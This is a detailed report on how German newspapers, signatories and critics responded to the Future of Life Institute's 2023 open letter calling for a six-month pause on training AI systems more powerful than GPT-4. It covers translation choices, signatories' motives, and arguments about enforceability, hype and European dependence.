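# The German-language press debate over the "Pause Giant AI Experiments" letter, March to April 2023

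## What the letter asked for and how German newspapers first reported it

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit, that called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It is dated 22 March 2023 and became news on 29 March. In Germany it started a press debate that ran through April, over whether anyone could enforce such a pause and whether FLI was worried about the right things. That debate soon became mixed with a political argument about banning ChatGPT.

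GPT-4 is a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue and respond to text. Its maker, the Californian company OpenAI, released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, but became known worldwide only after it released the public chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. According to WIRED's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023), the model scored highly on many academic tests but still made trivial logical mistakes and invented facts. By then Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI and was using its technology in the search engine Bing, and Google had rushed out a rival chatbot, Bard.

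In spring 2023, the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. According to Rothe's *Verbot von ChatGPT?*, a set of lecture slides from the Munich film school HFF, the draft sorted AI systems by risk and set rules for each class, from no duties for spam filters to a ban on social scoring.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, describes its purpose as steering powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme, large-scale risks. According to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), FLI staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations, and the other signatories learned of the text only when FLI asked them to sign. If so, Elon Musk, whose name led most of the headlines, presumably had no part in writing it. Some early reports called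 Musk's foundation FLI's main donor. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* carries a correction describing the foundation as a major donor rather than the primary one.

### The demands

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter of about 600 words from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), begins by claiming that AI systems able to compete with human intelligence pose "profound risks to society and humanity", and that laboratories are caught in an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that not even their creators can understand or reliably control. FLI then asks whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate all jobs (even the fulfilling ones), develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace us, or risk losing control of our civilisation. FLI did not want "unelected tech leaders" to decide these questions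 alone.

The letter also quoted OpenAI's own recent statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do the full range of human intellectual work. In it, the company had conceded that it might at some point be important to have independent reviewers look at future systems before training starts. FLI replied, "That point is now."

The demands come in this order:

1. All AI laboratories should immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors".
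2. If the laboratories cannot bring this about quickly, governments should step in and impose a moratorium.
3. Laboratories and independent experts should use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts to audit them. Any system that follows the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is the standard of proof in a criminal trial.
4. Research should turn to making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal".
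5. Developers should work with policymakers on new regulators dedicated to AI, oversight of highly capable systems and of large concentrations of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions that can cope with the economic and political disruption.

Training is the stage at which a model acquires its abilities from data, before anyone can use it. A pause on training would therefore not have affected ChatGPT or GPT-4 itself. Two days after publication, the Future of Life Institute clarified that the letter did not call for a ban on AI research in general or on products already on the market, and that the pause would affect only "a very small pool of actors".

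The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI later suggested the amount of computation used in a training run as a rough measure, with the pause applying above a set threshold. The letter also gives no method for verifying a halt, as WIRED pointed out at the time. FLI admitted that the governance reforms would take longer than six months, but hoped the pause would give the companies time to coordinate and direct political will towards the remaining reforms.

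### From 22 March to 29 March

FLI had planned to give journalists the letter early, under an embargo until a set hour. But someone shared it on social media too soon, and people added false names to the list of signatories, "maliciously", as FLI put it. In *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, Perrigo (2023) reported for TIME that the name of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had briefly appeared among the signatories, and that the magazine could not verify that all the signatures were genuine.

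That article went online at 04:01 UTC on Wednesday 29 March, which was 12:01 a.m. in New York and 6:01 a.m. in Germany. The timing looks like the end of an embargo. It also explains why some sources date the letter's publication to 28 March and others to 29 March, because Perrigo was already describing the list of signatories on the Tuesday. FLI has not said why it released the letter a week after the date written on it, but the letter had more than 1,000 signatures on the first morning, so FLI most likely spent that week collecting them.

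The letter's wording changed at the last moment. An early draft asked laboratories to pause training of systems beyond GPT-4, "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5". OpenAI told WIRED that it was not training GPT-5, and the final version omits the phrase.

The reported number of signatures depends heavily on the date. Perrigo reported more than 1,000 in the early hours of 29 March, and a few hours later Kahn (2023) reported over 1,100 in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Global Relay's *Musk and global tech experts urge pause in AI development* gives over 1,400 within a day of publication, at which point FLI paused the list "due to high demand". Reuters counted more than 1,800 on Friday 31 March. *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023), an interview published by the Technical University of Munich, put the number at about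 3,000 on 3 April. A signatory's blog post, *Call for an AI moratorium* (2023), put it at 30,000 by 5 May. FLI's page showed 31,810 in August 2026.

*Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) lists "over 30,000" signatories under the date 31 March, when Reuters reported 1,800. FLI probably edited the newsletter afterwards, so any claim that 30,000 experts signed in the first week is probably based on a later count.

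### The FAZ report

The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), a national daily, titled its news report *Offener Brief von Tech-Größen* (2023), "open letter from tech greats". The main headline reads "Gruppe um Elon Musk: Stoppt die Entwicklung noch größerer KIs" ("Group around Elon Musk: stop the development of even bigger AIs"). The report mentions more than 1,000 signatories, which is consistent with publication on the morning of 29 March. It quotes the central demand without the reference to GPT-5, so the FAZ was apparently working from the corrected text.

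The headline misleadingly attributes the letter to a group around Musk, but FLI wrote it and a long list of people signed it. The article names Musk first, then the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the Pinterest co-founder Evan Sharp, then the scientists Russell, Grady Booch, Bengio, Max Tegmark and Gary Marcus, and finally the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The FAZ correctly identifies Tegmark as a physicist who teaches at MIT but does not mention that he was also president of FLI. It introduces FLI only as an "amerikanische Denkfabrik" (American think tank) and does not describe its aims or donors.

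In its introductory lines, the FAZ presented the most far-reaching of the letter's four questions, whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation, as the culmination of the warning. It mentioned propaganda and jobs further down, in the same order as the letter.

The FAZ article quotes only the letter, with no comment from critics, individual signatories or OpenAI. Perrigo quoted no critic either, though two signatories explained their reasons to TIME. But critics were available for comment that day. DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023), which Germany's foreign broadcaster compiled in English from AP and Reuters, ends with Johanna Björklund, an AI researcher at Umeå University in Sweden, who thought such statements were "meant to raise hype" and asked for more transparency instead of a pause. At about the same time, Georg Rehm of the German research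 centre DFKI called the letter "nothing but hype" on a mailing list (Rehm, 2023).

The only German element in the FAZ article is a sentence on Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg start-up that develops "solche Systeme" (such systems). The sentence follows a list of others in the field (OpenAI with Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and Chinese universities), so a reader could easily conclude that the pause was aimed at Aleph Alpha too. The pause would have affected the company only if it was about to train a system more powerful than GPT-4, and the FAZ does not report whether it was. The article also does not mention the AI Act, so readers learned that FLI wanted new regulators but not that the EU had been working on a law for two years.

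The FAZ relays the six-month pause, the moratorium, the redirection of research and part of the governance list (regulators, monitoring, certification). It leaves out liability, watermarks and public money for safety research. Its largest omission is the safety protocols, which the laboratories were supposed to work on during the pause. Without them, the demand looks like a plain halt, and readers do not learn what would be different after six months.

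### The letter in German

The FAZ translation is mostly close and readable. In a few places the German carries a different weight:

| Letter | FAZ | Sense of the German |
|---|---|---|
| "nonhuman minds" | "nichtmenschliche Intelligenzen" | nonhuman intelligences |
| "aligned" | "abgestimmter" | more coordinated, better tuned |
| "human-competitive" | "menschlich-kompetitiv" | "humanly competitive", not an expression in normal use |
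| risks that are "manageable" | "überschaubar" | limited, easy to take in |
| "stepping back from" the race | "gestoppt" | stopped |
| "tracking" of AI systems | "Verfolgung" | tracking, but also pursuit or prosecution |

"Abgestimmter", the translation of "aligned", loses the most meaning. In AI research, an aligned system pursues the goals its makers or users intend. Such systems are difficult to build, which is a large part of why people at FLI feared a loss of control, because a very capable system with the wrong goals might be hard to stop. Germans use "abgestimmt" to describe a coordinated timetable or colours that go together. In the letter's list, the word appears between "robuster" and "vertrauenswürdiger" (more trustworthy), with no explanation of what the system is supposed to match. FLI's English letter uses "aligned" once and doesn't explain it either, so an English reader new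 to the subject would not have understood much more.

The translator had little choice with "minds", because the dictionary word, "Geist", also means spirit or ghost. But "künstliche Intelligenz" is the German for AI, so "nichtmenschliche Intelligenzen" sounds like a slightly grander name for AI programs, whereas "nonhuman minds" suggests something that thinks for itself. The FAZ also leaves out the sentence about "digital minds" that nobody can control, and together these two choices make the letter's strangest idea seem much less strange.

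"Gestoppt" ("stopped"), by contrast, makes the demand stronger. FLI wrote that it wanted "merely a stepping back" from the race to ever larger models, but the FAZ reported that the signatories demanded that the race be stopped. The FAZ has an ellipsis where the English sentence continues with "emergent capabilities", which are abilities that appear in larger models without anyone having planned them.

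The newspaper added some useful explanation of its own. It explained what ChatGPT is and what "Blackbox-Modell" means, namely that often nobody can trace why a large language model produced a particular statement. It also described the open question of how capable such systems might become if developers simply keep making them bigger, with more computing power and more data. FLI takes that point for granted, but a newcomer needs it to understand why anyone would worry about the successor to a chatbot.

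A reader new to the field would have learned that famous people, Musk first among them, wanted to stop the construction of bigger AI systems, that governments should step in if the companies refused, and that the fears ranged from propaganda to the end of human control. The article did not use the term AGI or explain how development was supposed to lead from ChatGPT to the loss of civilisation. It also included no second opinion, so readers could only decide whether to trust the names on the list.

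### Other early reports

A search found no readable copy of the first news reports in Der Spiegel, Süddeutsche Zeitung, Die Zeit, Handelsblatt or heise online. Their dates and headlines, the risks they led with and the people they quoted are therefore unknown here and cannot be inferred from the FAZ article.

DW reversed the FAZ's order of names. It began with Emad Mostaque, the head of the image-generation company Stability AI, followed by researchers at Google's laboratory DeepMind, then Bengio and Russell, and finally Musk and Wozniak. Unlike the FAZ, DW mentioned the EU's talks on AI rules, but neither report included a German voice. DW also described FLI as "primarily funded by Musk", the claim that Reuters later corrected.

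The Würzburg trade publisher Vogel took a much more excited tone. Its article, which survives in an English version on the site All About Industries without its original date, opens with a monster out of control and Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. It says the signatories fear that AI will become too good at "self-optimization" for anyone to control, an idea that is not in the letter. It also calls the laboratories' voluntary pause a "moratorium" on "further AI development" in general, although it later gives the GPT-4 limit correctly. But it reports the safety protocols and the whole governance list, including liability, and asks who would enforce such rules in China. The English version has "better calibrated" where the letter has "aligned", so the German original may well have used a form of "abgestimmt" too.

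Rothe's slides for film students in Munich contain a similar slip. They describe the letter as calling on laboratories to stop the "Entwicklung" (development) of systems more powerful than GPT-4, without mentioning training.

The earliest readable heise text on the subject is from April. Hahn wrote in *Open-source AI* that the call for a pause was by then "stirring up tempers and opposition", and gave most of the article to LAION, a German association that wanted research to go faster.

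## Who signed in Germany and what reasons they gave

Some Germans signed the letter and a few explained why, though the early FAZ and DW reports quoted no German signatory. Holger Hoos, who researches AI methods at RWTH Aachen University, gave the fullest explanation. He holds a Humboldt professorship, which the Humboldt Foundation awards to bring leading researchers from abroad to Germany.

### Holger Hoos

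In *Europe must invest in AI*, an undated Humboldt Foundation interview evidently from 2023, Hoos said he wanted people to use the pause to better understand the weaknesses of current systems and to work out which regulations would reduce the risks. His proposal was more modest than FLI's, since he mentioned neither the safety protocols nor the outside audits.

The interviewer asked whether six months was long enough, since the EU had already spent two years on its AI Act. Hoos expected the EU to finish the law that year. He would have liked more time to debate the consequences, but thought it unrealistic to hold back development for longer. He cared mainly that the call had started a public debate on whether to "let this kind of technology run wild".

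Hoos spent most of the interview on Europe. Microsoft and Google were leading the field almost alone, and he thought it was bad for a few profit-driven US corporations to control key technologies. He wanted governments to invest in AI as they had in sequencing the human genome. He said this would help small and medium-sized companies, which would otherwise have to buy the technology from the US corporations. He also asked the EU to build one large, internationally visible research centre (a "CERN for AI") for about €10 billion. He thought the EU could raise the money because it had raised similar sums during the pandemic. He answered those who thought Europe was too far behind by saying that most experts had once given Airbus no chance against Boeing.

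Hoos signed the call for a pause and then asked for €10 billion to help Europe catch up. These requests were compatible, because the pause was meant to cover only systems more powerful than GPT-4. A European laboratory could have spent those months building a model as good as GPT-4. Hoos did not make this argument, but a suspicious reader in California might have thought it was his motive, since pausing the leading developers helps those behind them. The help would have been small, though, because nobody can build a €10 billion research centre in six months.

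When Hoos talked about safety in the interview, he meant product safety. Engineers already use AI techniques to check that computer chips and software work properly. He wanted code written by AI to be as free of errors as possible, because faulty software creates security risks and economic losses. He thought public authorities should be responsible for this. He did not mention AGI, human extinction or a system that escapes its makers' control.

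Those subjects came up later. In December 2023 he sat on the panel for Science Media Center Germany's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023), a press briefing on AGI and alignment. Many of the titles in RWTH Aachen's list of his group's media appearances from 2024 to 2026 concern European computing power, funding and independence from the US. Two broadcasts from 2026 have "außer Kontrolle" (out of control) in their titles. These later appearances don't show what he thought when he signed, but one short interview is not enough to conclude that loss of control did not interest him.

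### Thomas Spaeing and the data protection officers

Thomas Spaeing chaired the BvD, the professional association of Germany's data protection officers, who check that companies and public authorities handle personal data lawfully. The BvD announced his signature on 5 April in the press release *6-monatige Pause für KI-Entwicklung* (2023). Spaeing complained that the necessary planning and supervision were missing, even though AI laboratories were in an out-of-control race to build systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control.

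Nearly all of this is a translation of the letter's opening paragraph. Spaeing made two additions in brackets. After "Planung" (planning) he added "gesellschaftliche Entwicklung" (the development of society), and after "Begleitung" (roughly, supervision along the way) he added "Prüfbarkeit, Risikomanagement" (testability, risk management). FLI had written about a possible "profound change in the history of life on Earth", which Spaeing's additions turn into work an auditor would recognise.

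The BvD's summary also changes the letter in a few places:

- Where FLI wanted systems to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the BvD has "jenseits jeden Zweifels", beyond any doubt. No engineer could meet that standard.
- FLI asked for liability for harm caused by AI. The BvD asks only for a "Diskurs" (debate) about liability to begin.
- The BvD leaves out the government moratorium altogether, so its readers learned of a pause but not of what FLI wanted to happen if the laboratories refused.
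- "Digital minds" becomes "digitale Intelligenzen", the same choice of noun that the FAZ had made for "nonhuman minds".

The BvD wrote the last paragraph itself, and it gives the clearest reason for a data protection officer to care about the letter. The association argued that if there were reliable standard procedures for testing AI systems, its members could use them to help companies and institutions adopt such systems safely and lawfully. Patients, customers, job applicants and employees could then trust that their data was safe and their fundamental rights were respected.

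A hospital or an employer that wants to use a language model will ask its data protection officer whether it may, and the officer can hardly answer if even the developers cannot explain what the model does. The officer would need those tests even if AI never threatened civilisation. So although Spaeing repeated FLI's sentence about loss of control, his association was more concerned with the everyday work of data protection officers. He signed for himself, and the BvD did not report that its members had voted on the signature or shared his view.

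### Matthias Wjst and the names on the list

Matthias Wjst, an epidemiologist in Munich, wrote on his blog that he had signed too, "although some other people may have signed for other reasons". He did not say what those reasons were, or what his own were. His post, *Call for an AI moratorium*, consists mostly of quotations from press reports. He quoted the passage about "profound risks to society and humanity", which may hint at his reasons. His remark is useful mainly as a reminder that the people who signed did not necessarily agree with each other.

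Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023) preserves a copy of that list from March, with 1,341 entries. Thirteen of them are professors at German universities:

| Field | Professors |
|---|---|
| Computer science and AI | Hector Geffner and Gerhard Lakemeyer (Aachen), Frank Hutter and Josif Grabocka (Freiburg), Markus Krötzsch (Dresden), Joachim Weickert (Saarland) |
| Psychology and linguistics | Alexander Schütz (Marburg), Thomas Wallis (Darmstadt), Harald Baayen (Tübingen) |
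| Law | Silja Voeneky (Freiburg), Georgios Gounalakis (Marburg) |
| Physics | Jens Niemeyer (Göttingen), Götz Neuneck (Hamburg, emeritus) |

Neuneck also gave his position as co-chairman of the Federation of German Scientists. From industry, the copy lists Marcus Frei, head of the robotics company NEXT. robotics, and has an entry for Patrick van der Smagt of the Volkswagen Group. Fewer than half of the professors worked in computer science, so most of the academic signatures from Germany in that first group came from people who used AI in another field or knew about it without working on it.

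Hoos, Spaeing and Wjst are not in the March copy and probably signed later, when the letter was already famous. The evidence for their signatures is public statements by them or by organisations close to them. The Future of Life Institute accepts either such a statement or direct contact with the signatory as grounds for marking a signature as verified. It says that for all published names it checks the email address, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of staff review the entry. Stefan Woltran, a computer scientist at TU Wien, and several others appear twice in the March copy, so these checks either came later or missed some duplicates.

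Most of these people left no public explanation that is easy to find. None of the three statements above appeared in a newspaper. Hoos spoke to the foundation behind his professorship, Spaeing used his association's press office and Wjst wrote on his own site. Der Spiegel, FAZ, Süddeutsche Zeitung, Die Zeit, Handelsblatt and heise may well have interviewed German signatories behind their paywalls, but no such interview has come to light. According to Science Media Center Germany's profile page *Prof. Dr. Frank Hutter*, Hutter gave the centre a statement on the risks of current AI research on 3 April. The centre supplies journalists with comments from experts, so at least one signatory was available to them within a week.

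### Loss of control or nearer worries

Two other signatories on the March list do not fit the contrast that Hoos and Spaeing might suggest between Germans with sober, regulatory reasons and Americans worried about the end of civilisation.

One is Karl von Wendt, a writer who also publishes as Karl Olsberg. In *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?*, Heil interviewed him about uncontrollable AI some time after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Von Wendt relied partly on the standing of others who had given similar warnings, such as Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He conceded that Kahneman was no expert on AI, but said he knew a great deal about the weaknesses of the human mind that make it hard to judge new and far-reaching risks. Those weaknesses can also lead people to overestimate unfamiliar risks, especially when the risks make a good story.

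The other is Hutter, who in May 2023 signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics. According to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, he also co-wrote a later expert warning. He probably had similar reasons for signing the pause letter two months before the extinction statement.

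Two of these signatories had mostly nearer-term concerns, two took loss of control or extinction seriously, and Wjst did not say. Five people are too few to estimate what the Germans on the list believed. They also spoke at different times and in different roles, and a chairman writing for data protection officers would be expected to focus on data protection.

Judith Simon, who teaches the ethics of information technology in Hamburg, had the impression that many of the letter's signatories had signed to send a signal, without sharing the fears of doomsday. She said this in *KI ist ein sehr konservatives Instrument* (2023), an interview with the German foreign-policy magazine IP.

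Some evidence for this comes from outside Germany. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), who wrote *Why They're Worried* for a course as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails requesting half-hour interviews to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early ones from MIT, and offered an online form to anyone short of time. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories in person. All the interviewees read and approved what the paper says about them.

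Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a real six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it. They signed anyway because they all thought AI development was moving too fast. Some hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, while others wanted to prompt regulators to act or get the public's attention. There were exceptions, such as the software researcher James Koppel, who argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build anything more powerful than GPT-4.

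Only about a quarter of the emails led to a contribution, and Struckman and Kupiec admit to "unabashed sampling bias". People who signed with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. The study also offers little evidence about Germany. None of the signatories it quotes by name worked there, and the first 150 entries in the March copy include only four people with German affiliations. The study does show that a signature was poor evidence of what someone feared, even among the experts whose names gave the letter its authority.

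Like the interviewees, Hoos valued the public debate more than the pause, and he called AI "too important to leave it to industry alone". Vardi praised the letter in almost the same terms, as the first public statement from many tech leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not want the whole world using an AI inside Microsoft Office modelled on a privileged young white man at a top university. Hoos also worried about dependence on Microsoft, but for economic reasons. He wanted Europe to respond by building its own models, while the interviewees mostly proposed regulation and a more careful culture in computer science.

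Data protection, Spaeing's main concern, is not one of the ten headings under which Struckman and Kupiec sort the signatories' worries in their study. Those headings range from misinformation and job losses to the water that ChatGPT uses.

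## The objections: enforcement, distraction and dependence

Ute Schmid, who holds the chair of cognitive systems at the University of Bamberg, signed the pause letter even though she thought nobody could carry out a pause. In the Nürnberger Nachrichten of 24 April, Jungkunz reported that Schmid wanted researchers, companies and politicians to decide together what they expected of AI in work, education, journalism and medicine, and what needed regulating. She feared a flood of propaganda. She also wanted Germany to keep up with the technology, because otherwise Germans would be customers of other countries and corporations.

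Critics argued that nobody could enforce a pause, that the Future of Life Institute was drawing attention away from harm AI was already doing, and that Europe should be building its own AI systems. At least one signatory agreed with much of this.

### Could anyone enforce a pause?

Andreas Krause, a computer scientist who chairs the AI Center at ETH Zurich, told ETH News in an undated interview (*A development freeze would jeopardise transparency*) that he thought the commercial and strategic interests behind the technology were too large for the demand to succeed. He also found it hard to say what a moratorium should restrict without distorting competition or holding up useful applications. If governments declared one anyway, he said, developers could carry on in secret. Research that had been mostly open would then be hidden, and outsiders could no longer find out which data a model had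 been trained on or what biases it had picked up.

This last point is the most serious, because it would make a failed pause worse than no pause. But Krause himself saw signs that the secrecy had already begun. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and architecture, and Hahn reported in her heise article that large companies withheld such information for competitive reasons. Competition had already produced much of the secrecy that Krause expected from a moratorium. The outside audits FLI wanted would at least have let auditors examine the systems.

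Urs Gasser, who holds the chair of public policy, governance and innovative technology at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), was blunter in the TUM interview of 3 April. He called a worldwide moratorium impossible to enforce and thought six months far too short to put the regulations the letter proposed into effect. He wanted developers to improve the technology step by step and adjust the safeguards as they went. In its answers to critics, FLI conceded that six months was too short, but not that a moratorium would be impossible to enforce.

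A worldwide pause would have had to include China, and anyone who stopped alone risked falling behind. Axel Spies, a German lawyer in Washington, wrote in *Tech Experts Are Calling for an AI Moratorium* that some critics feared a moratorium would give players outside Europe an advantage. This is odd, because the leading laboratories were American and would have been the first to stop. The worry makes more sense from an American point of view, since US laboratories would lose up to six months of their lead if they stopped and the Chinese ones did not. Whether that was dangerous depended on how long the lead was, which neither Krause nor Gasser estimated.

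The Future of Life Institute had already clarified that the pause would affect very few developers. That also helps with enforcement, because it is easier for governments to monitor a few companies with enormous computing centres than everyone who writes software.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from opponents of the pause. Germany's largest scientific supercomputer, JUWELS in Jülich, had about 4,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Jenia Jitsev, who leads a research group there and co-founded LAION, told heise that even machines of this kind were too small compared with those of the industrial laboratories. Jitsev wanted Europe to buy bigger computers, but if JUWELS was too small, no small team was likely to train a successor to GPT-4 unnoticed. Many small developers, such as the volunteers building the open chatbot OpenAssistant, were working far below the limit, so the pause would not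 have applied to them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy brief dated 12 April and revised a week later, supplied some of what was missing from the letter. Stein-Perlman (2023) lists the brief's seven recommendations in *FLI report*. Five take up demands from the letter, such as outside audits and liability. The other two are for governments to regulate access to computing power, rather than only oversee it as proposed in the letter, and to prevent and track leaks of AI models.

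A government might use audits and control over computing power to check that a laboratory had really stopped. If it knows who has bought large numbers of specialised chips, it knows roughly who can train a very large model, and it can send in auditors. The US had also restricted exports of the A100 chip to China since October 2022, so it had some influence over Chinese laboratories.

FLI had asked for a verifiable pause to begin immediately, but two weeks later it recommended that governments create the powers they would need to verify one. Setting up an agency, a chip register and a body of auditors would probably have taken longer than the pause itself.

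Peter Dabrock, a theologian at Erlangen and former chairman of the German Ethics Council, thought the signatories knew all this. He told Jungkunz that he did not want to accuse such shrewd people of believing programmers everywhere would close their laptops for six months because the letter asked them to. He took the letter as a signal to science, business, politics and schools to form powerful alliances while they could still influence the technology. His reading fits Struckman and Kupiec's interviews with signatories, few of whom had expected a real pause.

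This defends the signatories better than it defends the letter. They may have signed to send a signal, but the letter demanded an immediate, verifiable halt, so critics could fairly object that such a halt was impossible. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also seems to have wanted more than a signal. In *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023), published on 30 May, it complained that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and that competition had intensified. In September, when the six months were over, its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credited the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk.

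The critics were right that the laboratories would not stop voluntarily and that nobody could have organised a verified worldwide pause within weeks. Their stronger claim, that such a pause is impossible in principle, is much less certain. No government tried to impose one in 2023, so the letter's failure is poor evidence about what governments could enforce. The idea has also come back since, in FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence and in Anthropic's later proposal for a joint pause with verification, which the letter had left open.

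### Hype and present harms

On 30 March, Georg Rehm of the research centre DFKI dismissed the letter as hype on a mailing list. He was replying to a man who thought it was time to pause and reflect once hundreds of experts were raising the alarm. Rehm (2023) gave no argument of his own but referred the list to an essay in which Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked policymakers not to fall for the distractions of AI hype.

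The critique behind such posts is that talk of uncontrollable digital minds flatters the companies by making their products sound more powerful than they are, and that it draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now. The media scholar Roberto Simanowski summarised the second point in "Narrative der Weltbeglückung", a June 2023 essay in the political monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik*, citing a statement by Timnit Gebru and her co-authors. In his account, these critics wanted companies to disclose where their training data came from. They also objected to the use of badly paid workers in the Global South to label that data, and to the profits that companies made from material the public had created. A pause in training would not have solved any of these problems, though it might have given regulators time to work on them.

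Krzysztof Janowicz, writing from a University of California, Santa Barbara address, replied to Rehm on the same list. He pointed out that people already struggled to make sense of election results, wars and reactions to Covid measures. He feared that they would find it hard to keep civil order through the coming disruption of the job market while an unprecedented amount of content, including fake videos, poured in. Propaganda and jobs, both near-term concerns, were the subjects of the first two questions in FLI's letter, so dismissing the whole letter as science fiction means ignoring half of its questions.

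Schmid and Dabrock shared the worry about propaganda. Schmid thought people could now use a language model to write disinformation, which the model would then take in as new material and use to produce more. She called the prospect a complete catastrophe, thinking of the storming of the US Capitol and campaigns against vaccination. This would happen more slowly than she implied, because models take in new texts mainly when developers retrain them. Her remedy was good, fact-checked journalism, but Dabrock feared a growing gap between people who could pay for it and people who could not or did not want to.

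Gasser made the distraction argument more carefully than Rehm. He said the letter raised the "specter" of AGI when people should have been discussing the risks and opportunities of products just reaching the market. He also objected that it warned about successors to GPT-4 although ChatGPT was already spreading misinformation and bias. Finally, he argued that its dramatic demands obscured existing tools for governing AI. The OECD's AI principles, for example, came with more than 400 tools for putting them into practice, and the US standards institute NIST had published a 70-page guideline on finding and managing bias. Gasser also mentioned Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI system learns principles of good conduct and can then monitor another system's output. He wanted to know whether companies used such tools and whether OpenAI, for instance, fed its users' chats back into training.

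Gasser's complaint about ChatGPT is the most convincing, since the pause would have left ChatGPT as it was. His complaint about attention is harder to judge. He assumed that time spent on AGI was time taken away from bias and privacy, but he offered no evidence, and his own case suggests the opposite. When his university interviewed him about the letter, he spent most of the interview on audits, bias and the AI Act.

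Gasser also conceded that probably nobody knew how to train extremely powerful AI systems to be always reliable, helpful, honest and harmless. He still proposed developing the technology and its safeguards together, with stricter requirements for riskier applications and bans on some, such as autonomous weapons. This approach works as long as the failures are small enough to learn from. FLI feared a failure that would leave no chance to correct it, and Gasser did not discuss that case.

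The two sides were closer on policy than their language suggests. Gasser and FLI both wanted independent audits and clear legal rules. Gasser also wanted disadvantaged groups to have a say in the debate. None of the seven recommendations in FLI's brief mentions this, data protection or discrimination, although detailed rules on audits could cover the last two.

Krause was annoyed that people mixed serious risks such as misinformation with "science fiction" about machines taking over the world, which he thought made an informed discussion difficult. His colleague Alexander Ilic treated the fear of mass unemployment similarly. He expected that people who could work with AI would replace others more often than AI would replace whole jobs.

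Neither of them explained why a loss of control was impossible, but the philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald did in Hahn's article for heise. He thought the worry pointless because algorithms have neither intentions nor an instinct for power. "Their makers, however, have these in abundance", he added. He saw the real loss of control in a few managers and billionaires shaping everyone's future without public debate or legitimacy.

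Grunwald was right that the concentration of power was a danger, and FLI had also complained about unelected tech leaders. But his argument against the danger from AI systems themselves is weak. A program without an instinct for power can still do damage if it pursues a badly chosen goal very capably and people find it hard to stop. Pointing out that future systems are algorithms does not settle whether they would behave this way.

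The Berlin weekly Jungle World called the letter an urgent plea to stop for a moment, but objected that AI systems were still a long way from anything like a digital mind. It thought the mystique of AI was easy to dispel. The objection was fair as a comment on the letter's wording, because FLI had written of "ever more powerful digital minds", implying that laboratories already had some. It was less of an answer to people worried about how fast the systems were improving.

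Columnists at the large papers were discussing human control before they could have read the letter. The German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, published an opinion on AI on 20 March. According to Perlentaucher's *Ethikrat*, a collection of summaries from a daily press review, Andrian Kreye of the Süddeutsche Zeitung took its main message to be that AI must remain a tool under human control. Björn Hayer welcomed the opinion in the Frankfurter Rundschau as the heritage of the Enlightenment. Both articles appeared before 29 March, so neither is a response to the proposed pause. They do suggest that German readers already knew a calmer version of the question about control, which was about what tasks people should leave to machines.

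No column on the letter itself has been found in Der Spiegel, Süddeutsche Zeitung or Die Zeit. Der Spiegel had published a column on AI by 8 May, when Willison (2023) linked to it in *Künstliche Intelligenz*. He noted that the column quoted his blog, but he did not describe its argument.

Simanowski's June essay was the most sympathetic German commentary. He suggested reading the letter as a lesson from social media. Facebook's managers had pushed their product forward faster than they could understand its risks, and in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg had to tell US and European politicians that the company was only gradually coming to understand its own network. People who remembered this might well want AI companies to slow down early so that they would have less to apologise for later.

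He did not share all of FLI's fears, though. He was more troubled that language models tend to repeat the majority view in their training data. In his example, GPT-3 was asked to summarise an Australian bill for stricter gun laws, and its summary included a warning about losing the right to self-defence, a very American concern. This was a harm of existing systems, but Gasser had not listed it in that form and the talk shows were ignoring it. Critics who thought present harms mattered more than future ones had yet to agree on what the present harms were.

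### Build first

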